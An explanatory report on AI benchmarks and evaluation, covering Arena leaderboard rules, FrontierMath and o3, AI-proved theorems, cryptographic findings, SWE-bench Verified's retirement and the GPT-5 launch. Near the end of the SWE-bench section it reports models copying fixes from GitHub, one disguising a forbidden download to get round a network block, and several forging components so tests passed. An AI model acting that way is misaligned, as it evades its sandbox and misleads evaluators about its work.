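If a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, the rules that LMArena (2025) published on 27 May marked the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in after release. LMArena also promised to publish a list of retired models and all votes behind the leaderboard. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, treat any score that includes votes from before release as preliminary until enough new ones arrive. A developer that wants a score listed before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ.

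These rules would have caught the Maverick switch, but they do much less to stop developers from testing many variants and reporting only their best result. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. Arena still lets developers test many variants and withdraw them, and it still sends those scores only to the developer.

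### Preference and danger

An Arena rating measures which answers people like. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes this as persuasiveness to typical users on typical queries, as opposed to performance in long tasks with real consequences. The Decoder reports a similar complaint from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. He found Claude 3.5 one of the strongest models for everyday use, but it ranked much lower on the Arena, while small models with hardly any knowledge of the world ranked near the top.

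Hacking and weapons work require correct answers, and most Arena voters cannot check whether an answer is correct. A confident, neatly formatted explanation of a chemical process can win the vote even if the process would fail in a laboratory. The Arena also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded most of the material an agent would need for a long attack or research project.

Arena ratings are also unsuitable for capability thresholds in a safety policy, because a threshold needs an absolute measure and the ratings are only relative. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 100 points to every model's rating would change nothing. If all the leading models learned to break into computer networks in the same month, their ratings could stay the same.

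### The charts of 2026

Companies now give more space to tests of coding and office work, and arguments about presentation now concern those tests too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026), published on 24 July, charts scores at different effort settings, which control how much work the model puts into a task. Anthropic called the model the new state of the art on tests such as Frontier-Bench, a set of software engineering tasks. It also said that on CursorBench, another coding test, Opus 5 came within 0.5% of the best score of Claude Fable 5, a more expensive model, at half the cost per task. Whether Opus 5 comes out ahead on such a chart depends on whether the reader cares about the highest score or the best score for the money. Scores from different companies may also rest on different scaffolds.

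*Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) reports that within a week, users were complaining that Opus 5 buried its answers in explanation and rewrote large parts of a program to fix a small bug. These complaints are consistent with the charts, since a model can solve more tasks and still leave its users more work to review. Maier's main criticism concerns the launch page of the next model, Opus 5.5. He considers the page clear and honest, but objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the answer it gives. Meta's rating at least came from votes that a third party collected.

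The records Opus 5 set in its launch charts were a poor guide to its risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, dated the same day as the announcement, judged the model not more capable overall than Fable 5. The announcement put it behind Claude Mythos 5 on cybersecurity, so it did not extend what Anthropic's models could do in the area that worried safety teams most.

### What rankings can still establish

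Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, accepts most of the case against them. Quanta Magazine's profile *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026) sums up his view that benchmarking is "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". He defends benchmarks in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, arguing that rankings hold up much better than scores. In the 2010s researchers competed to classify the photographs in a collection called ImageNet. A model's accuracy changed from one set of images to another, but the order of the models stayed largely the same, even on ImageNot, a collection that researchers had made as unlike ImageNet as they could.

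Hardt doubts that this stability extends to language models. Nobody outside a company knows what its model was trained on, so a worse model may rank higher because it "crammed better for the test", as the small model did with Arena data. He proposes training every model on the same practice material before the test.

Combining many tasks into one ranking creates another problem, which Hardt compares to combining votes in an election. The more varied the tasks, the more the ranking depends on irrelevant changes. Adding a few weak models, for example, can reorder the leaders. The choice of tasks can also change the order. In October 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came fourth on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) reported that the model lost that place about a week later, when the firm updated the index.

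If Hardt is right, a safety team can use a well-run benchmark to decide which of two models to examine first, but not to determine whether either one is dangerous. Danger depends on a model's absolute level of ability, which is the part of a benchmark result that transfers worst to other settings.

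## Mathematics: from OpenAI's o3 score to proofs of open problems

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI reported a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics on which earlier models had scored about 2%. It also reported a record score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Critics soon found problems with how OpenAI had presented the FrontierMath score. Less than two years later, models could solve nearly all of FrontierMath and were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations.

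### The two tests

FrontierMath consists of original problems that typically take a specialist several hours, and the hardest take several days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the model can run code while it thinks, and it submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number. The answer is marked right or wrong, and the reasoning isn't graded.

An ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that o3 solved 75.7% of 100 private puzzles within a $10,000 spending limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. In the cheaper run, o3 made six attempts at each puzzle, which ARC Prize put at $2,680 in total at retail prices. The larger run made 1,024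 attempts at each puzzle and roughly halved the errors, but at the same rate it would have cost about $460,000.

Neither test involves weapons or hacking, but the ARC-AGI result mattered to safety teams because it suggested that a rich attacker could get much more from a model than a cheap safety test would reveal.

### OpenAI's access to the problems

Few people knew in December 2024 that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, which Epoch AI had introduced a month earlier without naming its funder. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* notes that the connection became public only when o3 set its record. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding either. The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* argues that they should have been able to consider this before agreeing to help.

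In January 2025 Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 questions, owned them, and could see all but 50 of them, with solutions. Epoch AI said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and admitted that it should have been more open itself.

No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a company can benefit from having the answers even if it doesn't train on them. It could score each version of a model on the problems and keep the changes that help, much as Meta chose among 27 variants on the Chatbot Arena. Epoch AI can use the 50 hidden questions to check for this, but only roughly, because a score of 25% on 50 questions has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

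### Why the released o3 scored lower

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. It scored about 10% on FrontierMath when Epoch AI tested it. On the private ARC-AGI puzzles, ARC Prize found that it scored 41% at the low setting and 53% at the medium one.

The released o3 was a different model from the preview. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had tuned the released model for chat and everyday use, and that every version on sale used less computing than the one tested in December. Unlike the released model, the preview had also trained on ARC-AGI's public practice puzzles. ARC Prize used the same private puzzles both times, so a change of questions can't explain the drop. The change of model and the reduced computing may both have contributed, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each did.

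The FrontierMath questions had also changed. OpenAI's figure came from 180 problems, and Epoch AI's from a later set of 290. That can't explain the whole gap, because if the released o3 had solved a quarter of the original 180 (45 problems) and none of the additional ones, it would still have scored almost 16% on the larger set. Computing time probably explains more. OpenAI had said in December that its 25% came from an aggressive computing setting, and TechCrunch noted that the December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's.

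The 25% was therefore a real result from a system that no customer could use. It overstated the coming product's score by more than double, but it was a better guide than the lower figure to what OpenAI could already do internally.

FrontierMath had many mistakes. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the set. If every mistake had made the official answer wrong, a perfect mathematician could have scored only 58%. Many of the mistakes were probably less serious, but systems-analysis.ru points out that scores from before and after the correction are not strictly comparable.

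### A gold medal and ten old solutions

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest in which the world's best school pupils have nine hours over two days to write full proofs for six problems. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved five of that year's six under the same time limits, without tools or internet access. Three former medallists marked its proofs and gave it 35 points out of 42, the cut-off for a gold medal. A Google DeepMind model got the same score, which the Olympiad's official markers confirmed.

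Public models were far behind on the same problems. The best of those tested by the project MathArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned about 31% of the points, too few for a bronze medal. Anyone who judged the state of AI by the products on sale that week would have greatly underestimated it, and OpenAI said it would not release a model this strong for months.

Three months later, in October 2025, OpenAI erred in the other direction by overstating what GPT-5 had done. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote that the model had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website tracking which of Erdős's more than 1,000 problems are open, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site listed a problem as open if he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers. Weil deleted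 the post.

Finding forgotten papers is useful to mathematicians, but the same skill could help someone planning an attack collect knowledge scattered across obscure sources. Proving something new is a different ability. In October 2025, GPT-5 had shown only that it could find forgotten papers.

### The results of 2026

The best FrontierMath score had reached 94% by September 2026, according to *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), a review of AI forecasts by the writer Benjamin Todd. Todd had expected faster progress than most people did, but had predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026.

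Models improved just as fast on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest section. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that in the autumn of 2025 GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in one run and eight across two runs. Within a year, GPT-6 Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, according to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

Epoch AI has since moved on to problems that have no known answer. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 significant Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, each stated in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Thomas Bloom selected the problems, and an AI system has to prove or disprove them within a fixed budget.

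Meanwhile, AI was also solving famous problems that weren't part of any benchmark. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof and a Lean version on 26 October, alongside *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, followed in November. It says that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. This limits as tightly as possible how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying that he had found a proof with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the proof came with no paper, only about 17 million lines of Lean source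 code. On 21 November the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematics library endorsed the proof. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes their statement of "full confidence".

In six papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The four-dimensional sphere is the higher-dimensional analogue of the surface of a ball. The conjecture said that any space that matches this sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains the difference with the function y = x³. The function is smooth, but its inverse, the cube root, is continuous without being smooth at zero, where its graph is vertical. The model constructed a space for which every continuous match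 with the sphere fails to be smooth in this way.

### What checking a proof in Lean adds

A proof in Lean consists of definitions, a statement and a chain of steps. A small program at Lean's core checks that each step follows from the definitions, earlier results and a few standard axioms, and rejects the proof if any step does not. Authors can mark steps as assumed, but Lean reports them. The public check of the Poincaré proof found no such steps, according to GeekRadar.

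This removes several weaknesses of benchmark scores. There is no answer key that could contain errors, as Epoch AI's did for many of its problems. A proof that a model finds on its thousandth attempt is as valid as one it finds on its first, whereas the best of Meta's 27 ratings was partly luck. Anyone with enough computing power can also rerun the check without trusting the company or reading the proof.

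Mathematicians have adjusted quickly to AI proofs. The OpenAI papers argue in two ways that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false, and only one of these arguments has a Lean proof. The other builds on work by the mathematician Kim Morrison, who welcomed the result but joked that the unchecked argument might be nonsense. Morrison (2026) wrote in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, "That's how late 2026 mathematics works, isn't it?" The papers also argue that there are infinitely many exotic four-dimensional spheres, which the Lean proof doesn't cover.

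People still have to check that the statement in Lean is the theorem they care about. Yates (2026) made this point in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* on the day of the Riemann announcement. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) makes the same point about proofs in cryptography, where the right statement is often less clear. The risk of a mismatch is small for a conjecture as old and precise as Riemann's.

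Lean can't show whether a result is new. It would have accepted formal versions of the ten Erdős solutions that GPT-5 found in old papers. It also can't show how much of the work the AI did, which matters because an estimate of risk depends on what the model can do alone. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the search from a simpler setting towards the final idea, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late on. When OpenAI announced another major result in September, mathematicians were already trading rumours about the origins of the proof. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

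Famous proofs also don't show how often models succeed, because companies announce the problems their models solve and rarely list the ones they don't. The First Proof project measures a success rate by choosing the problems itself. In October 2026 it gave five AI systems ten research problems, with 24 hours each and no human help, and 30 experts graded the anonymised answers. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven, for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, which runs the same model through a more elaborate scaffold, solved nine for $1,888. The problems were much smaller than the Riemann hypothesis, with known solutions of at most 12 pages, but these are typical results from a model that people can buy.

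Kimi K3, the only system in the test with an open-weight model, solved none of the problems. Reviewers found it generally weaker than the leading model of December 2025, so it is at least ten months behind the frontier. Epoch AI had estimated a lag of about four months on general benchmarks. The longer lag makes misuse of open-weight models less worrying, at least where the misuse requires this kind of reasoning.

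### Whether AI research will go the same way

Patel (2026), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that mathematics is a preview of what will happen to AI research. Earlier in the year, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

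The argument starts from how quickly AI has improved at mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won Olympiad gold, and in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that models solved the prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less. Mathematicians want to understand, so a new concept can be worth more to them than a hundred settled conjectures, while AI companies mainly want a training method that works, even if they can't explain it.

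Patel also thinks that much progress in AI comes from patiently combining known ideas, which is what models do best in mathematics. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It appeared in 2017, but many researchers had already identified its central mechanism, and Patel cites an AI researcher who believes someone could have invented it two years earlier.

The main objection is that much research, unlike mathematics, lacks checkable answers. Cindy Wu, a commenter quoted in Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), argues that before a model can improve a score, someone must define a score that captures what they want and that the model can't game. Wu considers this most of the work. Patel answers that AI research already has good metrics. The basic measure of progress in training a language model is how well it predicts unseen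 text, which a computer can calculate exactly. Patel suggests others, such as how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game and how many open mathematical problems it can solve.

The last suggestion is weak. Patel says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't work as a video editor, so a model can already succeed on open problems without general ability. Text prediction is a better candidate, but feedback is slower and more expensive than in mathematics. A computer can check most proofs in minutes or hours, while testing whether a new method works at full scale requires training a large model, which can take months. Small trial runs are cheaper, but their results don't always hold at full scale.

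Even so, Patel's argument doesn't depend on all research being checkable, since models that fall short on METR's judgment tasks could still speed up the parts with clear scores. That uneven speed-up would itself be a safety problem. Work on capabilities could advance faster than work on safety, because it is easy to measure whether a model predicts text better but hard to measure whether it would behave well with more power.

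Forecasters who know the mathematical results still disagree widely. In a debate hosted by Patel on 27 November (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

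Mathematical ability can lead directly to harm through cryptography, because much of the internet's security depends on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A model that finds a faster method can weaken a system without breaking into any computers.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) announced that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had found better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, and Anthropic published both.

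On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about more serious findings. While testing unreleased models in recent months, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish the details. According to the statement, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which use newer methods based on different mathematics.

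Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, reads the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse is imminent, but outsiders can't check this. Anyone with a computer could check the Riemann proof, whereas the companies have released no proof, method or exact date of discovery for the mathematical result that matters most for security. Secrecy is defensible because a published proof could serve as instructions for an attack, but it means the public must rely on the two companies to say whether the weaknesses exist and how severe they are.

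The companies are moving their own systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, starting with critical systems. This is some evidence that they take the findings seriously. The US National Security Agency had advised an immediate transition three days before the statement.

How urgent this is for everyone else depends on how soon others find the same weaknesses. If open-weight models are as far behind in cryptography as Kimi K3 was on First Proof's problems, they might not find them before late 2027. That estimate is a poor guide to closed models in other countries. Many organisations will also take far longer to replace their cryptography than two AI companies with a head start.

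## SWE-bench Verified: a coding benchmark from adoption to retirement

SWE-bench Verified was the standard measure of AI coding ability for about eighteen months. It graded code the way programmers check most software, with tests that run the code on examples. Unlike Lean, which can confirm that every step of a proof is correct, such tests can reject correct code or accept incorrect code. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after finding that many of its tests were faulty and that leading models had been trained on some of the answers.

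### From a bug report to a score

The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task is based on a reported bug or feature request that the project later resolved. The model gets the report and the code from before the change, and has to edit the code to resolve the report.

The model has no access to the tests, which come from the human programmer's fix. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others pass before and after the human fix, and check that the model hasn't broken anything else. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

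The programmers had written these tests for one particular fix, so the tests could reject other reasonable fixes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function ignored one of its settings. The developers decided to retire the setting and display a warning, and the test checks the exact wording of that warning. A model would fail the test if it made the setting work or worded the warning differently.

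OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of its tests for dangerous levels of autonomy under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Impossible tasks would make a model look less able to act alone than it was, so OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators and 93 software developers to examine 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to remove it. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 from the rest.

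GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The new tasks were easier on average, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the original had probably understated what models could do. The developers estimated that 196 of the 500 tasks would take a programmer under 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour.

Use of the score soon spread far beyond OpenAI's risk team. According to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic put it among the headline numbers of their launches, and the trade press reported it as proof that models were ready for business. OpenAI had also adopted the benchmark as one of its measures for forecasting how far models could act on their own, so any error in the score could carry over into those forecasts.

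### The audit of February 2026

The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the retirement, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were to blame. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

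- In 35.5%, the tests required a detail that the report did not mention. One test looks for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for additional behaviour. One human fix had repaired three faults at once. The task describes one of them, but the tests cover all three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The two main faults lower scores because they fail models that did what the report asked. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that 59.4% of 138 tasks is about 82, or 16.4% of the full 500, so the faults do not mean that most of the benchmark was broken.

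OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Since o3 reliably passed them, any tests that are too lenient are probably among these tasks. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stricter tests for the benchmark. These tests rejected about 20% of the code changes that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 entries, and all 30 entries changed rank.

Contamination also raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter. Some of the 31 successes may have been lucky guesses, but the 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months.

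OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, over 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID.

OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark rather than better programming. It published examples of memorised tasks but no count for each model, so the size of the effect is unknown. The faulty tests increased this effect, because a model that had memorised the human fix could reproduce the function name that the test required, while a more skilful model that had not been trained on the fix would fail.

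### What the maintainers rejected

A code change can pass the tests without cheating and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept. METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. METR did not tell them which were which.

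On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of the study's 95 tasks, but the maintainers would have accepted their changes on only about 21%. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR treated that rate as a perfect score, which raises the models' 21% to just over 30% (21% divided by 0.68). After this adjustment, METR puts the gap between the models' test pass rate and their acceptance rate at 24 percentage points, and concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

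Some rejected changes were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported fault. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than Anthropic's models.

The models had only one attempt, whereas human programmers normally revise a change after hearing the maintainer's objections. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. The study is good evidence that a score of 60% did not mean a model could fix 60% of real faults unaided, but it provides little evidence about the models of late 2026.

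In a side result of METR's study, the maintainers looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid change. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit, though it seems to contradict it, because a faulty test lowers a model's score only if the model's change is otherwise good, and many of the failed changes may have been wrong. The sample is also small.

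### The replacement

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI with 731 public tasks, many of which require changes to several files. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In June 2026, Anthropic reported the 80.3% score for Claude Fable 5, and The Decoder listed it beside 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

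A month later OpenAI withdrew its advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Human-supervised AI agents found faults in 27.4% of the tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found them in 34.1%. Overly strict tests and incomplete or misleading instructions lowered scores, while tests that checked too little raised them. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, so many of them could still be passed.

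Scale AI published a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro in October. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they repaired 391 tasks and removed 89. They also found that one leading model had copied the official fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those 351 tasks.

On the 642 tasks that remain, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% without internet access. Repairing the instructions clearly helped, since all the leading systems now solve 15 of the 18 repaired tasks that every model tested had previously failed. But blocking the internet doesn't stop a model from reproducing a fix from its training data. The benchmark is also nearly saturated, with the best model failing only four tasks.

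Epoch AI now labels its page on *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed", but the paper *TestJack* (October 2026) still calls the benchmark the de facto standard for testing coding agents.

### Four launches in one week

In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI launched models with scores on DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark. Marie (2026) warns in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that these scores did not come from one controlled experiment. The companies used different scaffolds and settings, disclosed only some of them, and took many of their rivals' scores from public leaderboards or one another's announcements.

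Two outside organisations ranked some of the same models on broader coding indexes: Artificial Analysis in *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and Epoch AI in Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

| Model | DeepSWE score at launch | Artificial Analysis coding index | Epoch AI software index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 75.4% | about 67 | – |
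| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 74.1% | 67 | 164 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 73.7% | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 67.4% | 70 | 167 |

Fable 5.1 had the lowest launch score but led Astra on both indexes, although OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, had called Astra state-of-the-art in software engineering. The indexes combine several tests, so they don't disprove any of the DeepSWE scores, and the gaps between models on them are small. By November, four models from four companies were within 0.9 percentage points of one another on DeepSWE's leaderboard, according to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026).

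Differences in testing can easily produce score gaps as large as those at launch. Marie notes that Claude Opus 5 scored 26.9% on AutomationBench, a test of agents, in Anthropic's table but 50.3% in Meta's. TechSpot reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on a benchmark of command-line work, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%.

The effect of the scaffold depends on the model. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds each. Changing the scaffold moved the score of Kimi K3, a strong model, by 1.7 points and that of Inkling, a weaker one, by 7.5 points. The launch scores on DeepSWE spanned 8 points, so they were weak evidence about which model was the best programmer.

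### An audit trail for every leaderboard

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also have to report how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the benchmark's makers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, they should also report the model's score on that part.

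The rule would also cover companies' internal benchmarks. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 had scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", without describing the tasks or how it had checked them. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported the model's SWE-bench Pro score with an asterisk about evidence of memorisation.

An audit trail would not have prevented the failure of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI published its developers' ratings in 2024, and all 82 of the faulty tasks had passed that review. Dan and colleagues found that some faults can be seen only when the tests reject a capable model's reasonable solution, so benchmark makers need to repeat their audits as models improve. Publishing the tests' unstated requirements also carries a risk, since future models may learn them in training.

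The second score is the most useful part of the proposal because it would have shown how much of the 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified remained without the faulty tasks. OpenAI has not published its 2026 verdicts on individual tasks, so nobody outside the company can calculate that figure from its audit. For results like those of September, readers would also need to know the scaffold, the effort setting and the time limit.

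### From coding to AI research and hacking

Programming is a large part of AI research, so a very low coding score is some evidence that a model can't do such research alone. That inference was reasonable in August 2024, when the best agents solved 20% of the original SWE-bench, although the faulty tests made it weaker than it looked. A score near 100% does not support the conclusion that a model can do AI research alone, because someone else has already chosen the problem in each task.

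High scores may not carry over to other programming tasks. *Don’t Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* tested models on new tasks based on Django, a web framework also used in SWE-bench, and found that the benchmark rankings often did not hold. In a September system card, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 advanced the frontier in coding. It also judged the model "well below" its human researchers and engineers, and rated the risk from automated AI research as low.

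Hacking has more in common with these tasks, since both require understanding unfamiliar code. But in SWE-bench the model is given a description of the fault and has to repair it, while an attacker has to find an unreported flaw and then exploit it. Developers therefore measure hacking separately. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on one such test, ExploitBench.

Records of a model's behavior during a coding test can be more informative about hacking than its score. When Dan and colleagues blocked internet access, Gemini 3.8 Flash disguised a forbidden download request as traffic to the one server it was allowed to contact, but the request failed. In other runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and Inkling forged software components that they couldn't download. Their solutions passed the tests on the machine where the models had worked, and failed only when the researchers graded them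 again on a clean copy.

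## Understated progress: the GPT-5 launch and studies of old models

Meta's Arena rating and the last records on SWE-bench Verified made models look better than they were. By contrast, many commentators underestimated progress after OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The launch went badly, and they concluded that AI had stopped improving, although tests at the time put the model on or above the existing trend.

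### A bad launch

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had encouraged high expectations. Marcus recalls in *GPT-5* that Altman advertised the livestream with a *Star Wars* film still that got almost six million views. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is here and Gary Marcus is not impressed*, Altman compared using the model to talking to an expert with a PhD.

The livestream contained two faulty charts, as FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) pointed out the same day. On a chart of coding scores, the bar for GPT-5 without extended reasoning, at 52.8%, was taller than an older model's bar for 69.1%. The 69.1% bar was no taller than another model's bar for 30.8%. Futurism's *Off the Charts* reports that Altman called this a "mega chart screwup" and that OpenAI corrected the charts in its blog post. Altman blamed tired staff who had been working late, according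 to Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch*.

The second chart compared how often GPT-5 and its predecessor o3 were deceptive on coding tasks. The labels read 50.0% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3, but o3's bar was much taller. Somatirtha reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5 Launch Hit by Chart Controversy, Altman Apologises* that OpenAI later changed GPT-5's figure to 16.5%. The bar had probably been right, so the mistaken label made GPT-5 look about three times as deceptive as OpenAI had found it to be.

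Many users disliked GPT-5's colder manner and wanted the older GPT-4o back, and more than 4,000 signed a petition within days. Altman admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the launch, according to Roytburg (2025) in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*. The company restored GPT-4o.

Some users also got worse answers than GPT-5 could give. GPT-5 combined a fast model and a slower reasoning model, with a router that sent each question to one of them. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that the router failed at launch, so hard questions could go to the fast, weaker model.

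Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming" in an essay that had over 163,000 views by the time he wrote a sequel. The sequel, *OpenAI’s Waterloo?*, collected similar verdicts from CNN and others. Newport's *New Yorker* article, *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, described GPT-5 as slightly better for some uses and worse for others. Wilkins wrote in *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We’ve Already Hit Peak AI* that progress was "slowing down to a crawl".

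### What the tests found

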